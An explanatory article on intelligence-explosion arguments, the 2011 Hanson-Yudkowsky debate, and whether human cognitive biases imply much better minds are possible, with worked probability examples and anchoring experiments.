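# Human cognitive biases and forecasts of an intelligence explosion

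## The question and the three arguments

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round speeding up the next, until they far exceed human ability. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether and when one will happen. Both sides have drawn on decades of psychology experiments, which show that people make systematic errors when they judge probabilities, quantities and plans. Some writers treat those errors as a sign that much better minds could exist, or as the reason most people expect too little of AI. Others use the same experiments to question the judgment of people who forecast an explosion.

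### The logic of an intelligence explosion

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by the statistician I. J. Good, which some later authors date to 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good thought it followed "unquestionably" that the ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, that those machines would design better ones still, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

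In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into steps, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. His time limits are loose, allowing centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination or deliberate prevention.

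Part of Chalmers's case that AI will arrive is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it faster. AI+ should follow because people can usually improve a method that has worked once. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's own argument. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

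Whether there is an explosion depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that built it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which a gain of 10 percent makes possible a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain is then about 21 percent, however many generations follow, so there is no explosion even though each generation improves on the last. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they set in early. He notes that small differences in ability among human designers seem to produce very large differences in what they design.

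In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the same condition with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first self-sustaining pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. That pace was manageable because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. Without them, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. For AI, Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" (k below 1), in which each further gain requires exponentially more computing power; a "combustion" (k just above 1), in which AI grows much as the world economy has grown; and an explosion (k far above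 1). In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask a version of the question that researchers can try to measure, which is whether doubling the cumulative research effort on AI software makes the software more or less than twice as good.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth assumption. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most versions of the explosion. Those versions assume hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Thorstad argues that good ideas instead become harder to find as research proceeds. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law, the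 doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into research. This is good evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence against an explosion, because better chips did little of the chip research themselves. In Good's loop, the machines that research produces also do the research, so the outcome depends on whether their labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

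### Possibility, feedback and dates

Discussions of an intelligence explosion usually combine three claims: that much better minds are possible, that AI progress will speed up further AI progress enough to cause runaway growth, and that this will happen by a given date.

Better minds could be possible without runaway feedback. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, engineers build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish little more than one would, because the easy discoveries are gone. Forecasters could also be right about the feedback but wrong about the date. Chalmers recounts that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky expected the singularity (another name for the explosion) by 2021. Both dates have passed, which counts against the forecasters' timing but not against the argument for feedback. Chalmers thought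 human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. This is a timeline forecast, which gives a date for reaching some level of AI but not the speed of improvement afterwards.

### What makes an error a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, measured against a stated standard such as probability theory or the true answer. Because the error is systematic, it pushes many people's answers in the same direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

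In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built a research programme on this idea. It is called "heuristics and biases", after their proposal that people answer hard questions with mental short cuts (heuristics) that usually serve well and sometimes mislead. In one problem, they described a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asked students which would record more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 answered "about the same", and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. By probability theory, the correct answer is the small hospital, which should see about 55 such days while the large one sees about 25, because small samples stray further from the average.

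Other experiments test only whether people's answers are consistent, so they don't require a correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. The wheel carried no information about the true percentage, so the two groups should have agreed.

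Without a standard to judge forecasts against, a critic can show disagreement but not bias. This is a problem in the debate about AI, because nobody can yet check forecasts of an intelligence explosion against the outcome. A critic can still test whether forecasters contradict themselves, for instance by changing their answers when only the wording of a question changes (a framing effect). The critic can also score the same people on forecasts that have already come due.

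### Scoring forecasts, and the view from outside

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. But a forecaster can achieve this by giving the long-run average every time, which does little to help anyone tell one case from another.

The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who gives every event 50 percent scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives 90 percent to an event that happens and 20 percent to one that does not, the squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the score is 0.025. If the forecaster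 had given the second event 80 percent, its squared gap would have been 0.64 and the score 0.325, worse than giving both events 50 percent. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster by.

Kahneman and Tversky also distinguished two ways of forecasting. The inside view works from the details of the case, such as how much AI tools speed up a laboratory and what a model of the feedback loop then implies. The outside view works from how similar cases turned out, but it is hard to decide which cases count as similar. One candidate is past predictions about AI, which Chalmers describes as a long series of optimistic forecasts followed by disappointment. Thorstad offers another, quantities that once grew at an accelerating rate. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed. Yudkowsky distrusts such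 comparisons and wants forecasters to study the underlying mechanism. The physicist Enrico Fermi, who ran the Chicago pile, knew when it would become self-sustaining because he understood how neutrons behaved, whereas extrapolating from earlier readings would have misled him badly.

### The three arguments in outline

The argument from human error is based on experiments showing that human thinking goes wrong in regular ways that a better design might avoid. These biases are therefore evidence that much better designs for minds exist and can be found. In 2011, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how large the gains could be. The argument is about whether better minds are possible, so extending it to runaway feedback requires a further premise about how much better such a mind would be at designing its successor.

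According to the underestimation argument, biases such as a poor feel for compound growth lead people to underestimate how much or how fast AI will progress. If so, widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion is weak evidence against one. The argument applies mainly to forecasts of when an explosion would happen. It also applies to forecasts of feedback, to the extent that people misjudge how a feedback loop compounds.

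According to the biased-forecaster argument, people who forecast an intelligence explosion expect too much or expect it too soon, because people overestimate how likely detailed stories are and underestimate how long plans will take. If so, their confidence is weak evidence for their forecasts. This argument also bears on dates and feedback, but not on whether better minds are possible.

All three arguments can be right at once. Suppose the public expects human-level AI in 2100, a forecaster expects it in 2027, and it arrives in 2045. Bias may explain both errors. The machines of 2045 might always answer the hospital problem correctly and still improve their successors by only 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, which would not be an intelligence explosion.

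### Forecasters and doubters in late 2026

In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, published by Axios on 28 September 2026, Olson (2026) reported that AI pioneers and executives were warning of a rapid intelligence explosion for which the world was not ready. A day earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) had made the sceptic's case, arguing among other things that AI automates only short stretches of research, that returns diminish, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating.

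Evidence against the last of these points soon appeared. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on its 11-week examination of the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

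The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Even a well-established doubling would show that the feedback loop exists, but not that its returns will stay high enough for an intelligence explosion.

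Several forecasters nonetheless moved their dates sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the much-read scenario *AI 2027*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that level a chance of under 4 percent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the report, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi)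 puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

These readings are not independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small community whose premises others hotly contest. The magazine found that even in this community, most expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

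Among the doubters, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam's November article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI. It reports that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam's figures and METR's do not strictly conflict, because his come from messy daily work and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clearer answers, and AI research includes plenty of both.

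## The argument that human errors show better minds are possible

### The 2011 debate

Yudkowsky used the argument from human error in a live debate with Robin Hanson at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, on 29 June 2011. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that whoever starts an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of the new world than the pioneers of farming or industry did of theirs, and Hanson argued against it. The two had already argued about the intelligence explosion on a shared blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and a transcript of the live debate.

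Yudkowsky imagined a small team that discovers a few deep principles of intelligence and builds, in its basement, an AI able to rewrite its own program. Hanson thought this had a small chance of happening and was glad that someone was working on it. Their main disagreement was about what makes a brain powerful. Yudkowsky stressed architecture, the general way a mind organises its thinking, as opposed to its knowledge or computing power. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights into architecture, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, before they could build a mind. Later in the evening he said that one or two might be enough for a machine to outcompete everyone else.

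Hanson stressed a mind's content, the facts, routines and strategies it has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York. Planners could build a better city in the desert, with the roads and pipes in the right places, but few people would move there, because a city's value lies mostly in the people already there and the many specific things they do.

Yudkowsky brought up human error twice. He first mentioned the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. In one version, four cards show 4, 7, A and K, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that a card with an even number on one side has a vowel on the other. The answer is the 4 and the K, because only an even number paired with a consonant can break the rule. Many people choose the 4 and the A, although nothing on the back of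 the A could break it. Later, an audience member asked whether the first artificial brain might run far more slowly than a human one. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should want to copy the human brain, which he called "a completely crap design", since psychologists had found "one hundred different ways" in which it reliably fails on simple-looking problems.

These remarks were a small part of Yudkowsky's case. A few days later, Hanson wrote a summary, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), in which he counted six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting that powerful architectural insights were still undiscovered, and answered each.

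| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. | Brain chemistry, or clever people marrying each other, could produce this pattern without any difference in architecture. |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning. | Minds must give up some accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real choices. |
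| Humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees. | Humans won by accumulating culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it. |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. | Most animals refuse to take orders, even when they are clever enough to understand them. |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields. | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, not new brains. |
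| Researchers on general AI work on architecture and share little content. | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights. |

The audience voted 45 to 40 for the motion before the debate and 33 to 32 against it afterwards. Both sides lost votes to the undecided. Hanson said his win probably showed little about him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

The two men agreed on more than one would guess from the vote. An audience member asked whether a time traveller could go a thousand years ahead and bring back an object the size of the room that could take over the present world. Hanson had "no doubt of that", and thought an object the size of a mobile phone could probably do it too. He had already granted that something the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain. He therefore accepted that much better minds are possible, but disputed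 that a few large insights would be enough to build one.

### Fuller versions of the argument

Other writers developed the point about human error at more length. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists "improved rationality" among the advantages machines could have over people. Sotala (2012) goes into more detail in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, where he considers what could make a mind running on a computer more effective than a human one, whether programmers write it from scratch or copy it from a brain. Along with faster hardware, self-modification and easy copying, he lists "human handicaps", which he divides into three classes of bias.

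One class of biases consists of mental shortcuts that save effort or rest on assumptions that no longer hold. When people predict how much a company will grow in five years, they may answer an easier question, such as how fast it has grown so far, and so overlook reasons the growth might stop. A digital mind could edit the shortcut, or replace it with a more careful method as its computing power increased.

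Another class of errors comes from treating all minds as human, which people do even when experimenters tell them not to. Sotala expects this to put people at a disadvantage in dealing with digital minds, though he thinks digital minds might misread people too. These errors have little to do with whether a machine could do better research.

The last class consists of beliefs that people hold because holding them is socially useful. For example, people may overrate their own chances of success because confidence attracts allies. This class has the clearest bearing on science. If human reasoning leans strongly enough towards popular or self-serving theories, Sotala writes, a mind without that bias "could be immensely more effective at reaching the correct theories". He does not try to measure how strong the bias is.

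Sotala also cites a 1998 finding by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that people with higher general intelligence were less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one had expected it all along. Sotala infers that limited computational capacity causes at least some human errors. This complicates the argument, because a machine could avoid those errors simply by having more computing power, so they would not be evidence of an undiscovered architecture.

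### Five premises

Yudkowsky never set the argument out formally in the debate. To get from experiments on human error to an intelligence explosion, however, one needs something like these premises:

1. People err systematically.
2. The errors come from the design of the human mind, not from limited time and computing power.
3. Removing the errors would greatly improve the ability to do research.
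4. Engineers can build machines without them.
5. The gains compound, so that each better mind can build one that is better still.

Experiments strongly support the claim that people err systematically. The hospital problem and the wheel of fortune experiment are two of many demonstrations, and neither Hanson nor Sotala disputes them.

The experiments offer mixed support for the claim that the errors come from the brain's design. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) collects several evolutionary explanations of bias. Some biases are rules of thumb for a brain with limited computing power. Others favour the less harmful mistake. Running from a stick that looks like a snake does less harm than ignoring a snake, so a good design would produce more false alarms than missed snakes. A third group may be artefacts that appear when experimenters set problems unlike those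 the mind evolved to solve. None of these explanations requires a badly designed brain. Removing the bias about snakes would make decisions worse, as long as bites do more harm than needless running.

Psychologists can partly separate these explanations. If people still make an error when they have plenty of time and a good reason to think hard, lack of time is unlikely to be the cause. But even an excellently designed mind would need shortcuts. Yudkowsky conceded in the debate that a mind has to approximate, because applying probability theory in full to everything it knows would take too much computation. An approximation that works well on most problems can still cause systematic errors on the rest.

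Psychology experiments provide much less evidence that removing biases would greatly improve research. They typically measure answers to short problems, whereas a research project takes months and involves many people, who check each other's work. Sotala notes that organisations use guidelines such as peer review to combat bias, although groups introduce errors too, such as groupthink. Scientists use statistics and computers, which replace many of the intuitive judgements that the experiments test. Being free of biases would therefore help a machine only to the extent that these remedies fail.

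Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to computer hardware, can also show how much time bias would have to waste for its removal to bring a large gain. Under this law, the speed-up from running a program on n processors is 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work that can be divided among them. However many processors there are, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − f), because the remaining work takes as long as before. The same limit applies to removing wasted time. If biased reasoning wastes a fifth of a research team's time, a team that wasted none would work 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, bias would have to be wasting nine tenths of the team's time. This calculation may understate the gain, because a bias could also stop people from ever considering a good idea, and that loss would not be counted as wasted time. Still, it is a reason to ask for evidence about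 research itself before assuming a large gain.

Only tests of machines, not experiments on people, can show whether engineers can build machines without human biases. Sotala thinks an AI written from scratch might never have these biases, but he says this advantage depends on how easy digital minds are to understand and modify. If a compact theory like relativity can explain the core of intelligence, a designer might correct an error at its source. If intelligence is more like a Swiss army knife, with many special tricks, each correction could be a separate and difficult project.

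Experiments on bias also provide no evidence that the gains compound. In an article about Sotala's paper for the technology think tank IEET, the philosopher John Danaher points out that machines could have decisive advantages over people without causing an intelligence explosion. To cause one, the advantages would have to help in designing better machines. Freedom from bias is also limited because a designer can remove a given bias only once. If the first machine always solves the Wason task correctly, its successors cannot improve on that.

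A defender can reply that a single gain might be enough. In Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy, one more layer of uranium could turn a dying reaction into a growing one. Removing biases might likewise raise the return on research enough for each generation to produce a bigger improvement than the last. But this reply works only if the return is already close to that threshold, and the Wason task does not show where the threshold lies.

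In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, where performance grows only with the logarithm of the work put in, a million units of work yield about 13.8 units of improvement (using natural logarithms). If the AI puts those 13.8 units back into the work, the total improvement rises by only about 0.00001 units. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) defends a similarly pessimistic view, arguing that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms are too high for an intelligence explosion. Even an AI with no human biases would need more data and hardware to keep growing, and the paper argues that having to find them would slow its growth further.

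### Hanson's objections and the defenders' answers

Hanson's main objection in 2011 was that a mind that checked every inference would be slow and use a great deal of energy, so a good design allows some errors. He also doubted that biases hurt people much "in typical real choices". Experiments on how much biases hurt people in practice can test that second claim.

Defenders can answer that computers face a different trade-off between accuracy and speed. In the debate, Yudkowsky compared a laptop running at about two billion cycles a second with a brain running at about two hundred. He said that a machine that could think as people do but a million times faster would do a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds. Such a machine could put a thousand times as much effort into checking each step and still work a thousand times faster than a person.

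Hanson had partly anticipated this. He agreed that cheaper computing would make future minds more reliable, but said it was "hardly a new architectural insight". The distinction between better hardware and a new insight matters for the Jane Street motion, because every competing team can buy faster chips, whereas one team might keep an insight secret. It matters much less for whether better minds are possible, since a mind that reasons more accurately is better even if the improvement comes from hardware.

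Hanson added objections in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by computer copies of human brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. Hanson likens a sudden takeover to a comic-book plot and gives fifteen reasons to doubt it. Three concern human error: people are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors, many so-called biases are useful adaptations to social life, and very smart AI will probably still have many biases.

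The point about ancestral tasks supports the argument as much as it weakens it. Human evolution did not select for skill at AI research, so a mind designed for research could plausibly do it much better. But the same history means that the errors need not reflect a general flaw in human thinking. People may lack specialised abilities, which a designer might have to supply one at a time.

Sotala's discussion contains an answer to the claim that biases are social adaptations. A belief can help someone win allies and still be false. Confidence in a weak theory, for example, may help a scientist's career but slow scientific progress. A machine with no career to protect could do without this bias. This answer assumes that developers do not recreate the social pressure, for instance by rewarding a machine for responses that please people.

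The claim that very smart AI would still have biases appears in a single clause of the passage, without a supporting argument. The most natural reason is again the need for short cuts, since even a very powerful computer has limits. Tests of language models, which have found some human biases but not others, are more direct evidence. Yudkowsky answered in the debate that a machine with access to its own code could run controlled experiments on its ways of thinking and keep the ones that worked better. A machine could also have many biases and still be a much better researcher than people if it made mistakes less often.

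The passage from *The Age of Em* makes fifteen claims in one paragraph. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites support these claims less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson's objections are therefore best read as alternative explanations that defenders of the argument need to rule out, not as proof that human biases are harmless.

Hanson's broader objection was that innovation is usually piecemeal. He argued that most of the value comes from many small improvements by many people, as when engineers gradually made locomotives faster and more efficient. Yudkowsky accepted that a mature technology improves this way, but thought a few large insights come first. His example was science, where people in many fields used the same basic method of experiment and then quickly developed their specialised skills.

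Sotala cites a 2010 report by advisers to the US president as evidence that better methods can bring large gains. According to the report, performance on a standard production planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This does not settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because such a gain could come from one breakthrough or from many small refinements, and general intelligence may be harder to improve than performance on a well-defined problem like production planning.

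In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky concentrated on whether gains compound. He observed that people have invented farming, science and computers but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic procedures by which they think. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. He added that evolution had not needed exponentially more effort for each step from early hominids to modern humans, though he called his version of this history "incredibly oversimplified". These arguments bear on runaway feedback far more directly than the list of human biases does. They would be equally strong if people solved every logic puzzle correctly, so the case for an explosion depends little on bias.

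### How much should biases change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the existence of human biases should change the probability that large design gains remain undiscovered. Suppose someone initially puts that probability at 20 percent. The effect of learning that people have many biases depends on how likely those biases would be if such gains existed and how likely they would be if no such gains existed.

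Suppose biases are 95 percent likely if the gains exist and 90 percent likely if they do not. Then:

- biases and large gains together have a probability of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19;
- biases without large gains have a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72;
- given biases, the probability of large gains is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72), or about 21 percent.

The evidence has hardly changed the estimate. If biases are instead 90 percent likely with large gains and only 30 percent likely without them, the products are 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 and 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent. Biases are much stronger evidence for large gains in this second case, even though they are slightly less likely given such gains than in the first.

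The argument therefore depends on whether biases would be rare if there were no large undiscovered gains. More evidence that people have biases does not help, because both sides already accept that they do. Each of Hanson's objections describes a way in which biases could be common even in a mind close to the best that its resources allow. If the need for short cuts, the benefits of social beliefs and the oddity of laboratory puzzles make biases almost inevitable, the first calculation is closer to the truth.

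A defender of something like the second calculation would have to find errors that a well-designed mind would avoid with almost no extra resources. The Wason task is a weaker candidate than it looks. A few lines of code can solve it, but only after someone has worked out the logical form of the rule. A person has to recognise that form in ordinary language, using a brain that also has to deal with every other kind of problem.

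The biases are also not independent pieces of evidence. In the first calculation, a bias is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely with large gains as without them. If each of Yudkowsky's hundred failures were independent evidence of that strength, together they would raise the estimate from 20 percent to about 98 percent. But if limited computing power explains fifty of them, those fifty provide little more evidence about undiscovered designs than one of them does.

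The 20 percent starting point is only an illustration, and a person who began at 80 percent would end up well above these figures. Hanson already granted that vastly better minds are possible. For him, the question was whether a few architectural insights would produce them, and most of the biases in the psychology literature seem about as likely whether or not a few would be enough.

### Architecture, content and computing power since 2011

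Developments in AI since the debate have tested parts of both men's views, though many of their statements were too loose to score precisely.

Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts into a database by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified itself but soon stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that Eurisko knew too little, and Hanson agreed. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky objected that Lenat had since spent fifteen years adding knowledge without the expected takeoff. Hanson acknowledged in his summary that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind, and Cyc has contributed almost nothing to today's leading AI systems.

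Hanson's more general point about content has held up better. Modern language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and would be far less capable without it. Yudkowsky did foresee a machine absorbing human knowledge from the internet, but he pictured a machine that was already intelligent before it started reading. Language models gained much of their ability from the reading itself.

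The best evidence for Yudkowsky's view came in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached a superhuman level at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated human skill counted for little. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to advance quickly without much content. Go has fixed rules and allows millions of practice games, but most research offers neither. For StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, DeepMind started by training its program to imitate human players.

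On computing power, Hanson's view has held up better. He wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously". A year later, AlexNet, an image-recognition program, began the modern boom in neural networks. AlexNet's basic method was decades old, but its creators used graphics chips to train a much larger network than had been practical before. Over the next eight years or so, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. In 2008 Yudkowsky had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the time. The growth in computing power does not refute this estimate, which was about what is possible in principle, but anyone who had used it to predict the path of AI research would have been badly surprised.

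Hanson also expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread among competitors, as in other industries. Yudkowsky compared AI projects to separate species, each developing on its own. Most leading systems now use the same family of neural networks, the transformer, and a better technique found in one laboratory often helps others. This makes it harder for one team to keep a decisive insight to itself, although companies still withhold many details.

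It is harder to decide whether progress has come from a few large insights or many small ones. The transformer is a simple design that works for text, images and sound, which fits Yudkowsky's belief in general principles. Developers have since improved it with many adjustments and far more computing power, which fits Hanson's account. The two men never agreed on how big a discovery had to be to count as an insight, so each can cite part of this history as support.

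On balance, the record supports Hanson's view of how much architecture alone would achieve. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because humans did nearly all the research during most of this period, and Yudkowsky predicted the fastest progress for after machines take over that work.

In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that an intelligence explosion remained as hypothetical as it had been in Good's day. It reported that no AI architecture had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help, and that language models' training errors were still falling along the expected curve, with no sign of acceleration. The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relates a model's errors to the resources used to train it. It could stay smooth even if AI tools were halving the time researchers needed to develop the next model.

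Such a curve could miss a change like the speedup in Anthropic's progress that METR found in November 2026 and attributed partly to AI. People still direct the research, so the speedup falls short of AI improving without human help. It also has little in common with the route Yudkowsky described in 2011, in which a few insights produce a mind free of human failings. The models that now help with AI research learned largely from what people wrote, and psychologists have found that language models share some of the biases Yudkowsky cited as flaws in the human brain.

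## Experiments on whether human biases are costly defects

Two of the five premises behind the argument from human error are about people, so psychologists can test them without waiting for better machines. One is that the errors come from the design of the human mind rather than from limited time and computing power. The other is that removing the errors would bring large gains.

### Anchoring and the cost of thinking

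Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the number a person started from. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. They concluded that people start from the number, adjust it towards what they know, and stop too soon. The effect held up when the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and it was larger than in the original study of those questions.

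A mind with limited time may do best to stop thinking before it has removed all bias from its answer. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled a mind that improves its first guess through a series of small, partly random steps. After enough steps, the first guess no longer affects the answer. But each step takes time, and a reasonably good decision is possible long before that point, so the best number of steps can leave the answer biased towards the first guess. This is an example of resource-rational analysis, which compares people with the best possible use of limited time and computing power instead of with a perfect reasoner.

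A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that everything a person knows about the United Nations points to 25 percent. Each step halves the distance between the current guess and 25, and costs 4 points of effort. Each percentage point of error in the final answer costs 1 point. A person who starts at 65 then faces these costs:

| Steps taken | Answer | Cost of error | Cost of effort | Total |
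|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 18.5 |

The best policy is to stop after three steps and answer 30. Someone with the same knowledge who starts at 10 should stop after one step, at 17.5, because a second step would lose 4 points and reduce the error by only 3.75. The two people give different answers because of an irrelevant number, although both made the best use of their effort.

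Now suppose that each step takes a thousandth of the time. The first person should take 13 steps and the second 11, and both will finish within a hundredth of a percentage point of 25. The bias nearly disappears, though only the speed of thinking has changed. If human anchoring works this way, it supports Hanson's reply that a good design trades some accuracy for speed. It also suggests that a faster mind would be more accurate, but it is not evidence of an undiscovered architecture.

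Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the idea by asking participants to predict when a passenger would get on a bus, given a timetable and ten earlier departure times. Participants lost 30 points per second in some rounds, 10 points per unit of error in some, and both or neither in others. The stakes were small, at one cent per 100 points.

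In the first experiment, 24 people worked from their own starting guesses, which the researchers estimated from the pattern of answers. People moved 58 percent of the way from the starting guess to the correct answer when they lost points only for errors, and 20 percent when they lost points only for time. In the second experiment, 43 people first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time, much as in the wheel of fortune experiment. The corresponding figures were 44 and 25 percent.

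People therefore anchor less when the penalty for errors is higher and more when the penalty for taking time is higher, which one would not expect if anchoring were a fixed flaw. The result does not show that people stop adjusting at the best point. As Lieder and colleagues acknowledge, they tested only two levels of each penalty, so people might have been switching between a quick way of estimating and a slow one. The remaining gap of 42 percent or more is also hard to interpret, because the buses left at partly random times and even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to adjust too little.

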